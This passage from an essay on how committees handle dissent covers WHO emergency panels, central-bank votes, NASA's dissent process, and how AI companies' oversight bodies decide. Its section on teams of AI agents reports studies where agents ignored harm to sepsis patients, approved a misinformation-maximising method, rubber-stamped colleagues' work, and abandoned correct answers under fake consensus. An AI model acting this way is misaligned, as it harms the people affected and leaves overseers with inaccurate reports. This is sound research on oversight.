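One such committee met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020. WHO (2020) reported that the committee's members had "divergent views" and advised against declaring an emergency, although they agreed that the situation was urgent. They reached the same conclusion when they met again the next day, after the authorities had announced that public transport in Wuhan would close. By then China had 557 confirmed cases, 17 of them fatal. Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'*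 (2020) quotes the chair, Didier Houssin, as saying that half the members favoured a declaration.

The members had told one another what they thought, and their chair described the split to the press, so pluralistic ignorance can't explain this outcome. The committee struggled to turn an even split into advice and ended up advising the default.

Several members thought it too early to declare an emergency because of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice. A yes-or-no question hides how worried people are, since a member who puts the chance of an emergency just under 50% gives the same answer as one who sees hardly any danger. The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

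A week later, China had 7,711 confirmed cases, almost 14 times as many, and 18 other countries had a total of 83, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020). The virus had spread from person to person in three countries outside China. The committee now agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency.

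The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting on 22 January. It recommended that future declarations follow the precautionary principle where warranted, as with respiratory infections, which would put more of the burden of proof on those who want to wait. It is harder to say how much harm the week's delay did. The Panel called February 2020 a lost month because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration.

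### Mpox, and an emergency without a consensus

On 23 June 2022, by contrast, a divided committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, then called monkeypox. WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) records that Tedros accepted the advice. He later revealed that 11 members had opposed a declaration and three had supported it.

The committee met again on 21 July, with 15 of its 16 members present. By then WHO (2022) had counted 14,533 cases, up from 3,040 before the first meeting. This time nine members opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it, according to Reuters' *WHO’s Tedros acted as tie-breaker to break disagreement over Monkeypox designation* (2022). Tedros declared one two days later. No Director-General had done so without the committee's endorsement since the system began in 2005, according to EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox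 an international emergency* (2022).

The committee works by consensus rather than majority, so Tedros could say that he had acted as a tie-breaker even though it had split 9–6. In the press conference transcript (WHO, 2022), he explained that members hold a *tour de table*, a check on where each of them stands. He didn't call it a vote, because a vote would imply that the committee decides. *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak* (Health Policy Watch, 2022) reported that he called the split "very close" for a group that usually reaches consensus. The nine would have won under majority rule, but because they and the other six had not reached consensus, WHO's head of emergencies, Mike Ryan, could say that Tedros was not going against the committee.

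Consensus therefore gave Tedros more freedom than a majority vote would have. He could have used that freedom in January 2020, since he held the same post under the same regulations. A split panel is less likely to leave a danger unattended if someone above it has the authority and the will to act.

The nine members had a respectable case, because WHO had not raised its risk assessment since June and still rated the risk as moderate everywhere except Europe, where the rating was high. In October the committee agreed by consensus that mpox still met the criteria, according to WHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022). This doesn't show that the six had been right in July, because the emergency was already in place by October, and some members who had been reluctant to start one may have been just as reluctant to end it.

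WHO's member states amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments added a level called a "pandemic emergency" above the original one, for outbreaks that overwhelm health systems and cause severe disruption. The January 2020 committee had wanted a level below the original one. A committee with the same evidence today would still have to answer yes or no on the original level.

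An AI company could give its reviewers a middle option, such as releasing a model to a few hundred customers under close monitoring. Reviewers who now keep quiet because stopping a release seems drastic might speak up in support of this option. But a divided panel might choose it every time to avoid an argument, even when the model should not be released at all.

### What publication did to the Fed's discussions

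Federal Reserve staff used to tape FOMC meetings to help them write the minutes. Most members learned only in 1993, during a congressional inquiry, that the staff had also kept typed transcripts. The committee then agreed to publish transcripts after a five-year delay. Each member's vote was already public, so the main change was that outsiders would now read the discussion.

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in a 2008 paper, *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the interest-rate proposals of the chairman, Alan Greenspan, once they knew that the public would eventually read their words. But other things also changed after 1993. Greenspan's reputation grew through the decade, and his colleagues may have deferred to him for that reason.

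In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat tried to separate the effect of publication from the effect of changes in the economy by comparing newer members with experienced ones. Newer members still have a reputation to make, so publication should affect them more, whereas a change in the economy should affect everybody. The researchers used software that sorts words into topics to compare what members talked about before and after 1993.

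The study found that when the committee reviewed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures than before, which suggests that they prepared better. When the committee debated what to do about interest rates, newer members participated less and kept closer to the subjects Greenspan raised. A famous chairman may also intimidate newcomers more than longer-serving members, which weakens the comparison, but that wouldn't explain the better preparation.

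Hansen and his colleagues also measured how far one member's choice of topics affected what others discussed afterwards. By this measure, newer members became more influential after 1993, and the researchers concluded that the gain from preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity. However, greater influence over topics doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Conformity may also do more harm on a safety panel than on a rate-setting committee, because a single awkward objection can be the most valuable contribution. The five-year delay in publication didn't prevent conformity, so an AI company shouldn't assume that a similar delay will make its reviewers speak freely.

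### Named votes and collective decisions

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members with one vote each, and the Bank publishes how each of them voted. In August 2005 a 5–4 majority outvoted the governor, Mervyn King, to cut interest rates. In August 2025 four members wanted to leave rates unchanged, four wanted a cut of a quarter of a percentage point, and one wanted a cut of half a point. No option had a majority, so the committee voted again, and the member who had wanted the larger cut backed the smaller one, which passed 5–4. A committee that needed consensus might well have left rates unchanged.

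The Bank treats discussion differently from voting. In a 2014 review of its practices, Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, recommended keeping members' early deliberations private. He proposed publishing transcripts only of the later meeting, where members explain and cast their votes, and only after eight years. The Bank agreed. Members can try out an argument and drop it without the public knowing, but they have to defend their final position. Given what happened at the Fed, this arrangement seems sensible.

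Named votes do not guarantee independent thinking, because a member can vote for a view she has adopted from her colleagues. The committee published its votes throughout the period for which critics later accused it of groupthink over inflation.

The European Central Bank takes the opposite approach. Its Governing Council usually seeks consensus, and the published accounts of its meetings describe members' arguments without naming who made them. Most members are governors of national central banks. If their votes were public, a governor who voted for higher rates during a recession at home could face pressure from her own government. Anonymity protects her from that pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing who gave a warning or who ignored it. Comparing the two banks' records can't show which approach works better, because they serve very different economies and choose their members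 differently.

A reviewer who has to defend her vote by name has a reason to read the test log, but also to protect herself. If only managers who want the release will see her vote, approving is safer for her. If a regulator or a court might read it after an accident, refusing looks safer, and she may start to refuse models that she believes are harmless. If the company asked the seven reviewers to sign their votes and showed the signatures only to the managers responsible for the release, it might get more diligent reviewers but fewer objections.

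## Assigned dissenters and named owners of safety

Voting rules treat the seven reviewers alike, but the company could give one of them a special job. It could ask her to argue against the release, so the group hears at least one objection. Or it could make her responsible for finding out whether the model is safe, which would give her a reason to open the test log.

### Objecting on assignment

A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred option at the group's request, whatever she privately thinks. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether this works as well as sincere dissent.

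Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) gives Nemeth's account of one experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people agreed with her that the amount should be low. In some groups a third person, B, agreed too. In others B argued for a high amount, either as B's real opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers had prepared all the messages in advance, so B's arguments were the same in both versions. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held.

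They may have reacted that way because they didn't know what B really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed. Authentic dissent worked better than all three, including the devil's advocate who believed the assigned position.

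So if the chair asks one of the four doubters to play devil's advocate, this may weaken her objection, because her colleagues can attribute it to the role. Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". But a doubter who is afraid to speak may welcome the excuse. Nemeth's experiments can't measure that benefit, because B always spoke.

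*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites two reviews in which devil's advocates and similar techniques improved group decisions. The writer Varol (2018) therefore goes too far in concluding from Nemeth's research that appointing a devil's advocate doesn't work. Nemeth mostly measured individuals' ideas rather than group decisions. Schulz-Hardt's team suspects that some of the benefit of these techniques comes from the more structured discussion they require, in which case a good agenda might help as much as a devil's advocate.

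### Genuine disagreement

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied real disagreement in a hidden-profile task. Students in groups of three chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But each student read only part of this information, and in that part C looked slightly worse than the others. The researchers asked each student which candidate they preferred and used the answers to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

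| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
| --- | --- |
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All members had read everything | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody was right, although the difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One of the groups that agreed only exchanged preferences and chose a candidate without mentioning any facts. Whether members split two to one or all preferred different candidates made no difference to the results.

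The 62% is a less reliable measure of what one correct dissenter can do, because the researchers could not randomly assign students to prefer C. The students who did prefer C may have been better at persuading others or at judging candidates.

Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit when they gave group members conflicting information. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the method produced the intended mix of opinions in at most 15 of the 57 groups.

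A company could therefore do more by choosing reviewers who are likely to disagree than by telling one reviewer to pretend to disagree. It would still have to get them to voice their disagreement. The seven reviewers were split four to three before their meeting, but the split didn't help because nobody heard about it.

### NASA's dissent channel

The Columbia disaster shows how disagreement can fail to reach the people who decide. Shuttle managers learned of the foam strike from camera footage the day after launch, according to NASA (2013). Rodney Rocha, an engineer who wanted images of the wing, drafted but never sent an email calling the decision not to request them "bordering on irresponsible".

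The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent authority over technical requirements, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA responded by assigning named people, called technical authorities, to oversee projects independently. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists three fields for them: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine.

Technical authorities also help move what NASA now calls a Formal Dissent through the organisation. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines this as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone believes is not in NASA's best interests and is important enough for higher management to review. A dissent can go up to the head of the agency. At the time of Challenger, by contrast, an official could say that his reporting chain had not required him to pass on the engineers' objections.

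The procedure requires a senior manager to resolve the dispute, which should help people who think objecting is pointless. It does less for people who are afraid, since the dissenter must ask for it by name. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* also requires a dissent to have a sound rationale, and remarks such as "The other alternative is better" do not qualify. This keeps trivial disputes away from senior managers, but it may also lead an engineer with a vague worry to dismiss it as trivial.

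NASA reports numerous cases in which a dissenting opinion led to improvements. These cases can't show how often people who should have dissented kept quiet. NASA seems aware of this problem, because its *Dissenting Opinions* asks project managers to actively look for dissent.

Even dissent from senior officials may not stop a launch. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared themselves "no-go" for the second shuttle flight after Columbia, because foam might break off again. When the agency's head, Michael Griffin, decided to fly anyway, they did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely. Whether or not Griffin was right, he had heard the objection before he decided, and it was clear to everyone that the decision was his.

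### Asking someone to keep watch

Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, tested what happens when one bystander accepts a duty. In the summer of 1972, his team staged thefts at Jones Beach in New York. One accomplice left a portable radio on a blanket, and another stole it. Before leaving, the first accomplice had asked some of the people nearby to watch the radio, and they had agreed. About 95% of them stopped the thief, compared with 20% of people who had not agreed to watch it. Moriarty found the same pattern when his team staged thefts of a suitcase in self-service cafeterias.

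People who had agreed to watch were also more likely to *notice* the theft. This is an important advantage of giving someone a duty, because most remedies for silence don't help when a reviewer never looked at the evidence.

Later studies support the importance of commitment. In a pretest for the staged thefts in *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft* (Austin, 1979), no bystanders intervened without a prior verbal commitment. In *Promises on the go*, German students received €4. Of those who had promised to return at least half, 63% did so, compared with 22% of those who were given the choice without making a promise. Breaking the promise had no foreseeable penalty. In a second experiment, about half of the students kept a commitment to post a card, whether or not it included the word "promise". Many people evidently feel bound by a small agreement, but many also break one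 when nobody is checking.

The duty is easier to carry out on a beach than on a review panel. The theft was obvious, and stopping the thief didn't mean contradicting a boss. A person asked to watch a radio also knows exactly what to look for, unlike a reviewer asked to make sure a model is safe.

A duty can also solve the volunteer's dilemma by settling who acts. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, players could steal from groups whose members could pay to punish them. When punishment was available, players stole less from groups of five if the cost of punishing varied among members than if it was the same for all. In the groups with unequal costs, one member was the obvious person to act, even though nobody had appointed her. In groups of two, the difference in theft was not statistically significant.

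### Bankers with named duties

Britain has tried naming who is responsible for what across its banking industry. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". Since March 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime, every senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities. The bank must also assign certain duties, such as preventing financial crime, to named people.

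Regulators can punish a manager for a bank's rule-breaking in her area if they show that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original law would have made her prove that she had taken such steps, but the government dropped this reversed burden of proof before the regime began.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority, evaluated it in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was improving behaviour. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own regulator. All the banks came under the regime at the same time, so there is no similar group outside it to compare them with. The survey suggests that large organisations can divide up responsibility in writing without finding the exercise useless, but it does not show that doing so has prevented any particular failure.

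### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can set up the same team of AI agents thirty times to see what happens when one member is responsible for safety, which they can't do with a bank or a space agency. AI agents are language models that use tools, such as a computer's file system, to carry out tasks.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. When all the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. In consulting tasks, colleagues didn't respond to agents that raised ethical concerns and left them off later emails. In a software task, one agent approved a colleague's method for maximising misinformation even though it had built a more balanced method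 itself. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause and for remedies. Its clearest results come from a medical task in which the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and any discharged sepsis patient would die.

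The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, even if the program treats nobody else. A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 of the 100 patients, so it misses at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents had to choose which goal to give up.

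In the basic team, one manager agent divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The coding agents shared a folder but could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models and compared the team with a single agent using the same model.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

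### Testing, finding and fixing

A coding agent responsible for one-eighth of a program can do its part well and never learn that the whole program is sending sick patients home. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for three behaviours that dividing the work this way might prevent: testing the complete program on real records, noticing that it was failing patients, and then trying to fix it. They had another Claude model read the transcripts, judge whether any agent had done each of these, and support every yes with a quotation.

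Mythos Preview's teams did all three less than the single agent did, despite having nine agents that could have done them. Some agents that saw the harm ignored it, argued that it didn't need fixing or left it to another agent. Across the five models, at least one agent on the team discovered harm in an average of only 27% of runs, although some of the other runs may have had little harm to discover.

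The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. If the single agent catches more cases only because it tests, finds and fixes more, its advantage should disappear in runs where the agents behaved alike. The single agent's advantage averaged 24.1 points across all five models.

| Runs compared | Single agent's remaining advantage |
| --- | --- |
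| All runs | 24.1 points |
| Runs alike in testing | 18.4 points |
| Runs alike in testing and discovering harm | 16.8 points |
| Runs alike in testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours account for 20.2 of the 24.1 points (84%). For Mythos Preview alone, the figure is 79%. Most of the fall is in the last row, so the difference in fixing seems to matter more on this task than the difference in testing.

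The researchers acknowledge that the 84% does not prove the behaviours caused that much of the gap. They assigned agents to teams at random but did not assign anyone to test or fix. If the agents in a run were more cautious for some other reason, that caution might have led to both more fixing and better results. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had turned out, so hindsight could have influenced it, much as it influences historians of failed committees. Requiring quotations reduces that risk but does not remove it.

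### What helped the teams

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the basic team.

- **Review.** Other agents had to approve each coder's work. In one version, the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole program.
- **Group chat.** All nine agents could discuss the work in a shared channel.
- **Shared responsibility.** Every coder had instructions to treat the safety of the whole program as its personal responsibility.
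- **Escalation.** Coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, which decided what to do.
- **A safety lead.** One of the eight coders became responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it.
- **A safety document.** Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote down what the program had to do to be safe and gave the document to every coder.

Only the safety lead and the document together reliably brought the teams up to the level of a single agent. Review, escalation and shared responsibility did not. The group chat helped Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 somewhat but was unreliable overall. The table shows the average gains for the changes in the researchers' regression.

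| Change to the basic team | Extra sepsis cases caught | Share of the gain that the three behaviours explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 84% |

The document seems to have worked differently from the lead. It did not increase testing or discovery, so the researchers think it made each coder more cautious about its own part. The lead was responsible for the whole program and could repair it.

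Telling all eight coders that safety was their personal duty did much less than giving that duty to one of them, the lead, although the lead was also the only one with that job. This failure of shared responsibility is especially relevant to committees. A company that announces "safety is everyone's responsibility" may be making the same mistake.

Naumov and Tao's theorem about giving one person the final decision leads to similar advice, but it concerns who could have prevented an outcome, not whether anyone tries to prevent it.

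### Weaker results on other tasks

In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. The list had to attract views while keeping misinformation below 5%. The most popular articles were mostly false, and any list of 50 had to include at least five false ones, or 10%.

Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between the team and the single agent, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other four models. An operator therefore can't assume that a model's teams will behave well on one task because they did on another.

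The lead and the document together were again the most reliable change, but they only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. The lead alone raised the score by an average of 1.5 points, which chance could easily explain. Testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 16% of the single agent's advantage, a result that fell just short of statistical significance. At least one agent discovered harm in only 7% of the basic team's runs. A program that spreads misinformation may appear to work well, so an owner of safety may not recognise that there is a problem to fix.

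In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals. For teams running on Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the proposals' ethics scores above a single agent's. With most other models, the gap between team and single-agent scores was smaller to begin with.

All these results come from Claude models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. Shen and colleagues found no clear gap for OpenAI's GPT models, and GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team. When they replaced Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed on the consulting and sepsis tasks. However, three later models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, had large gaps in the later sepsis study. The two studies organised their teams differently, so the comparison is imperfect.

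### Giving in to other agents

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested something closer to Asch's experiment. They gave models problems along with an invented consensus among other AI models on a wrong answer. With two simulated models in agreement, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on one set of problems, and it fell to 23% on a set of programming problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also sometimes went along with the wrong answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

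In some cases the model worked out the right answer in its written reasoning and then gave the wrong one, which looks like normative influence. Despite its title, the experiment has less to do with diffusion of responsibility, because the models always had to answer.

Resisting a wrong majority and taking responsibility for a team's work seem to be separate abilities. Sonnet 4.6 did not give in to simulated colleagues, but its teams recommended noticeably more misinformation than a single agent did.

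### From agents to people

Like the AI groups that failed at hidden profiles, these teams failed without any fear for careers or friendships. Dividing up a task and telling each worker to do one part can be enough to cause this kind of failure. A human organisation that has made it safe to speak up may therefore still have nobody checking the whole system.

We can learn little about people from the size of the effects. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, so a coder that stays within its assigned part may just be doing what it was told. A human engineer who saw that the whole program was discharging dying patients might feel horrified and tell someone. Nine copies of one model also have the same blind spots, whereas committee members differ in what they know and care about. The agents may also have learned diffusion of responsibility from human writing.

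The remedy may also work differently in human groups. A human safety lead might worry about promotion, which an AI one doesn't, and might hesitate to overrule a colleague even with the authority to change any part of a product. Moriarty's beach experiment is some evidence that named duties work for people, but nobody has run the equivalent of the sepsis study on human review panels.

### What a named owner costs

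If a named owner of safety misses a danger, is away or gives way under pressure, the group may have no other safeguard. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, had something like this role before the Challenger launch, and he gave way to a more senior manager. An owner who reports to the people who want to go ahead may be easier to persuade than a whole panel, so NASA had good reason to try to make its technical authorities independent.

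Naming an owner may also make the other members less vigilant. Forsyth and colleagues found that students who named someone else as the group's leader claimed less responsibility themselves. To see how much this could matter, suppose that one objection is enough to stop a dangerous release and that reviewers decide independently. Assume that without an owner each reviewer has a 31% chance of objecting, the rate at which listeners in the largest groups went for help in the seizure experiment, and that a named owner has an 85% chance, the rate for listeners who were alone.

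| Arrangement | Chance that nobody objects |
| --- | --- |
| Seven reviewers and no owner | 7% |
| One owner, with the other six as likely to object as before | 2% |
| One owner, with the other six each objecting 5% of the time | 11% |

Naming an owner makes the company safer only if the other six each still object at least 11% of the time. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether *any* agent tested or fixed the program, so their main results don't show whether the other seven coders did less when one became the safety lead.

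A named owner may also become a scapegoat. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many could not use their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million and its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a key supplier was ready. They fined no other executive, although the board had approved the move. The regulators had found a failure of his own, so he was not necessarily a scapegoat, but someone in his position might understandably feel like one.

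A safety owner may refuse safe releases if she fears blame for accidents, or approve dangerous ones if she fears blame for delays. She may also accept responsibility on paper without the power to stop anything. That is the worst arrangement for her, and possibly for the company, because her colleagues will believe that someone is in charge of safety.

If the company named one of the seven reviewers as the owner of the Friday decision, it could avoid some of these problems by letting her delay the release herself and appointing a deputy for when she is away. It should also keep requiring the other six to state their positions, so they can less easily leave the decision to her.

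## How AI companies' oversight bodies are set up to decide

The seven reviewers are imaginary, but large AI companies have groups that do similar work. The companies' published policies are fairly clear about who decides whether to release a risky model, but much less detailed about how the groups' members reach a judgement or what happens to their doubts.

### OpenAI's three bodies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the closest match to the seven. Its members are leaders from different parts of the company, and they review test results and safeguards before releases that might create new risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The group can recommend a release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest changes. Chief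 executive Sam Altman or someone he designates then decides.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't delay a release by withholding its advice, because the company's framework lets leadership decide without it. Leadership appoints the members, who serve one-year terms, and the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The chair's power to decide prevents the kind of deadlock that troubled WHO's emergency committee. But the chair could send leadership a recommendation that most members oppose, and the framework doesn't require the chair to report their disagreement. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation.

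On paper, OpenAI puts the burden of proof on those who want to release a model once it crosses a "High" threshold, for example by giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. If the model crosses a higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

A lot depends on who has to prove whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with newer laws, reports that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one because it couldn't rule that out. This is the reverse of what Thiokol's engineers faced, but it describes past practice and isn't a binding rule. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the burden earlier, by requiring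 developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, has more power than the advisory group. When the board created it in May 2024, Altman was a member and it only made recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. The committee and the full board had authority to delay a release. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*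 (2026).

It is less clear what happens if the committee does nothing. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, describes the nonprofit as having approval rights over safety decisions, including the power to halt a release. If the company needs the committee's approval, a model stays unreleased until the committee acts, but if the committee only has the power to halt a release, the company can go ahead without a decision. A resolution of the nonprofit's board would settle this, but it is not public.

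OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns go well beyond existential risks (Fortune, 2025). He has also testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice and met no pushback, so its power is not just theoretical. But its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

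Little is public about a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. In the October 2026 open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed it, along with the other two bodies, as responsible for overseeing safety. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has to consult it.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model was safe enough to go ahead. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and an independent trust before proceeding. Neither body had to approve the decision, so a model could still be released if the directors and trustees said nothing.

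The officer in 2025, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. He presumably understood the models better than an outsider, but he helped to judge work he also helped to lead. NASA tried to avoid this conflict by giving its technical authorities no responsibility for cost or schedule.

Anthropic designed its trust to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. According to Stokel-Walker, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. A board with a trust-appointed majority could replace the chief executive, but that would be a drastic response to one doubtful release. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such a release.

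Google DeepMind's councils include the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council, which focuses on extreme risks from very capable future systems. Under the February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance function" had judged the safety case adequate, so the default was not to release it. The framework listed these two councils and a third Google body, joined by "and/or", as examples of who would approve plans for dealing with a dangerous capability, but it didn't specify which of them had to act.

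The table compares the bodies on the same questions. The answers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from those 2025 policies, which both companies have since revised.

| Question | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's scaling officer and chief executive | Google DeepMind's councils |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must anyone ask it? | Yes, for releases the framework covers, but leadership can decide without it | Leadership briefs it on major releases | Yes, both | Yes, at a critical capability level, but which council is unclear |
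| What if it says nothing? | Leadership can release the model | Unclear | The model waits | The model waits |
| Must each member state a position? | No rule | No published rule | In effect, since both must approve | No rule |
| Is dissent recorded or published? | Reasoning recorded, but no rule on dissent | No published rule | Staff feedback goes to the board and trust, but no rule on publishing dissent | No rule |
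| Who can overrule it? | The chief executive, then the board | Not stated | The board, through its general authority over management | Not stated |
| Who can stop a release? | The chief executive, the committee or the board | The committee itself | Either of the two | The council reviewing the safety case |
| Who can stop a training run? | The chief executive, who must do so at the Critical threshold | Unclear | Either of the two | Not stated |

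### What the experiments would predict

Researchers have not published observations of these bodies at work, so applying the experiments to them is inference. The most obvious worry is that members with doubts will stay silent, because none of the larger groups has a published rule that every member must state a position. Four doubters on the Safety Advisory Group could go as unheard as the four reviewers. They would also be questioning a release by the leaders who decide whether to reappoint them. In its framework, OpenAI asks the group to strive for recommendations that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which could discourage a member whose worry is real but vague.

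A more likely problem for the Safety and Security Committee is missing facts. Part-time directors learn about a model mainly from the people who built and tested it. In a hidden profile, members can pool what they know, but the most worrying fact about a model may be known only to an engineer who isn't at the meeting. Requiring every director to state a position wouldn't reveal that fact.

Dividing the work could make this worse. In July 2026 OpenAI split up the team that had assessed catastrophic risks and gave biological and cyber risks separate owners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The article's criticism was that "no single team now holds the whole picture". In the experiments with AI agents, teams did badly when each agent looked after its own part and none looked after the whole. But OpenAI's new risk owners have named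 duties, and the Safety Advisory Group still reviews the whole model, so the comparison only suggests where problems might arise.

The layers of oversight also divide the blame. Altman could refuse a release, and the committee could halt one he had approved. Both would be responsible for a bad release under Naumov and Tao's definition, and each could blame the other. The advisory group would not be responsible, since it can't guarantee any outcome.

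Staff who disagree with a decision may have no obvious way to say so. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns covers breaches of the law and intentional breaches of company policy on AI safety. An engineer who thinks a lawful release is a mistake isn't reporting misconduct. NASA's Formal Dissent process was designed for that kind of disagreement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is somewhat broader than its policy on raising concerns, because it lets employees raise concerns about how OpenAI implements the framework.

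A channel also works only if people dare to use it. In the October letter, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The company denies punishing them for being outspoken and says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Research on employee silence suggests that the remaining staff's beliefs about the firings will affect their willingness to object, whichever account is right.

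### What outside rules require

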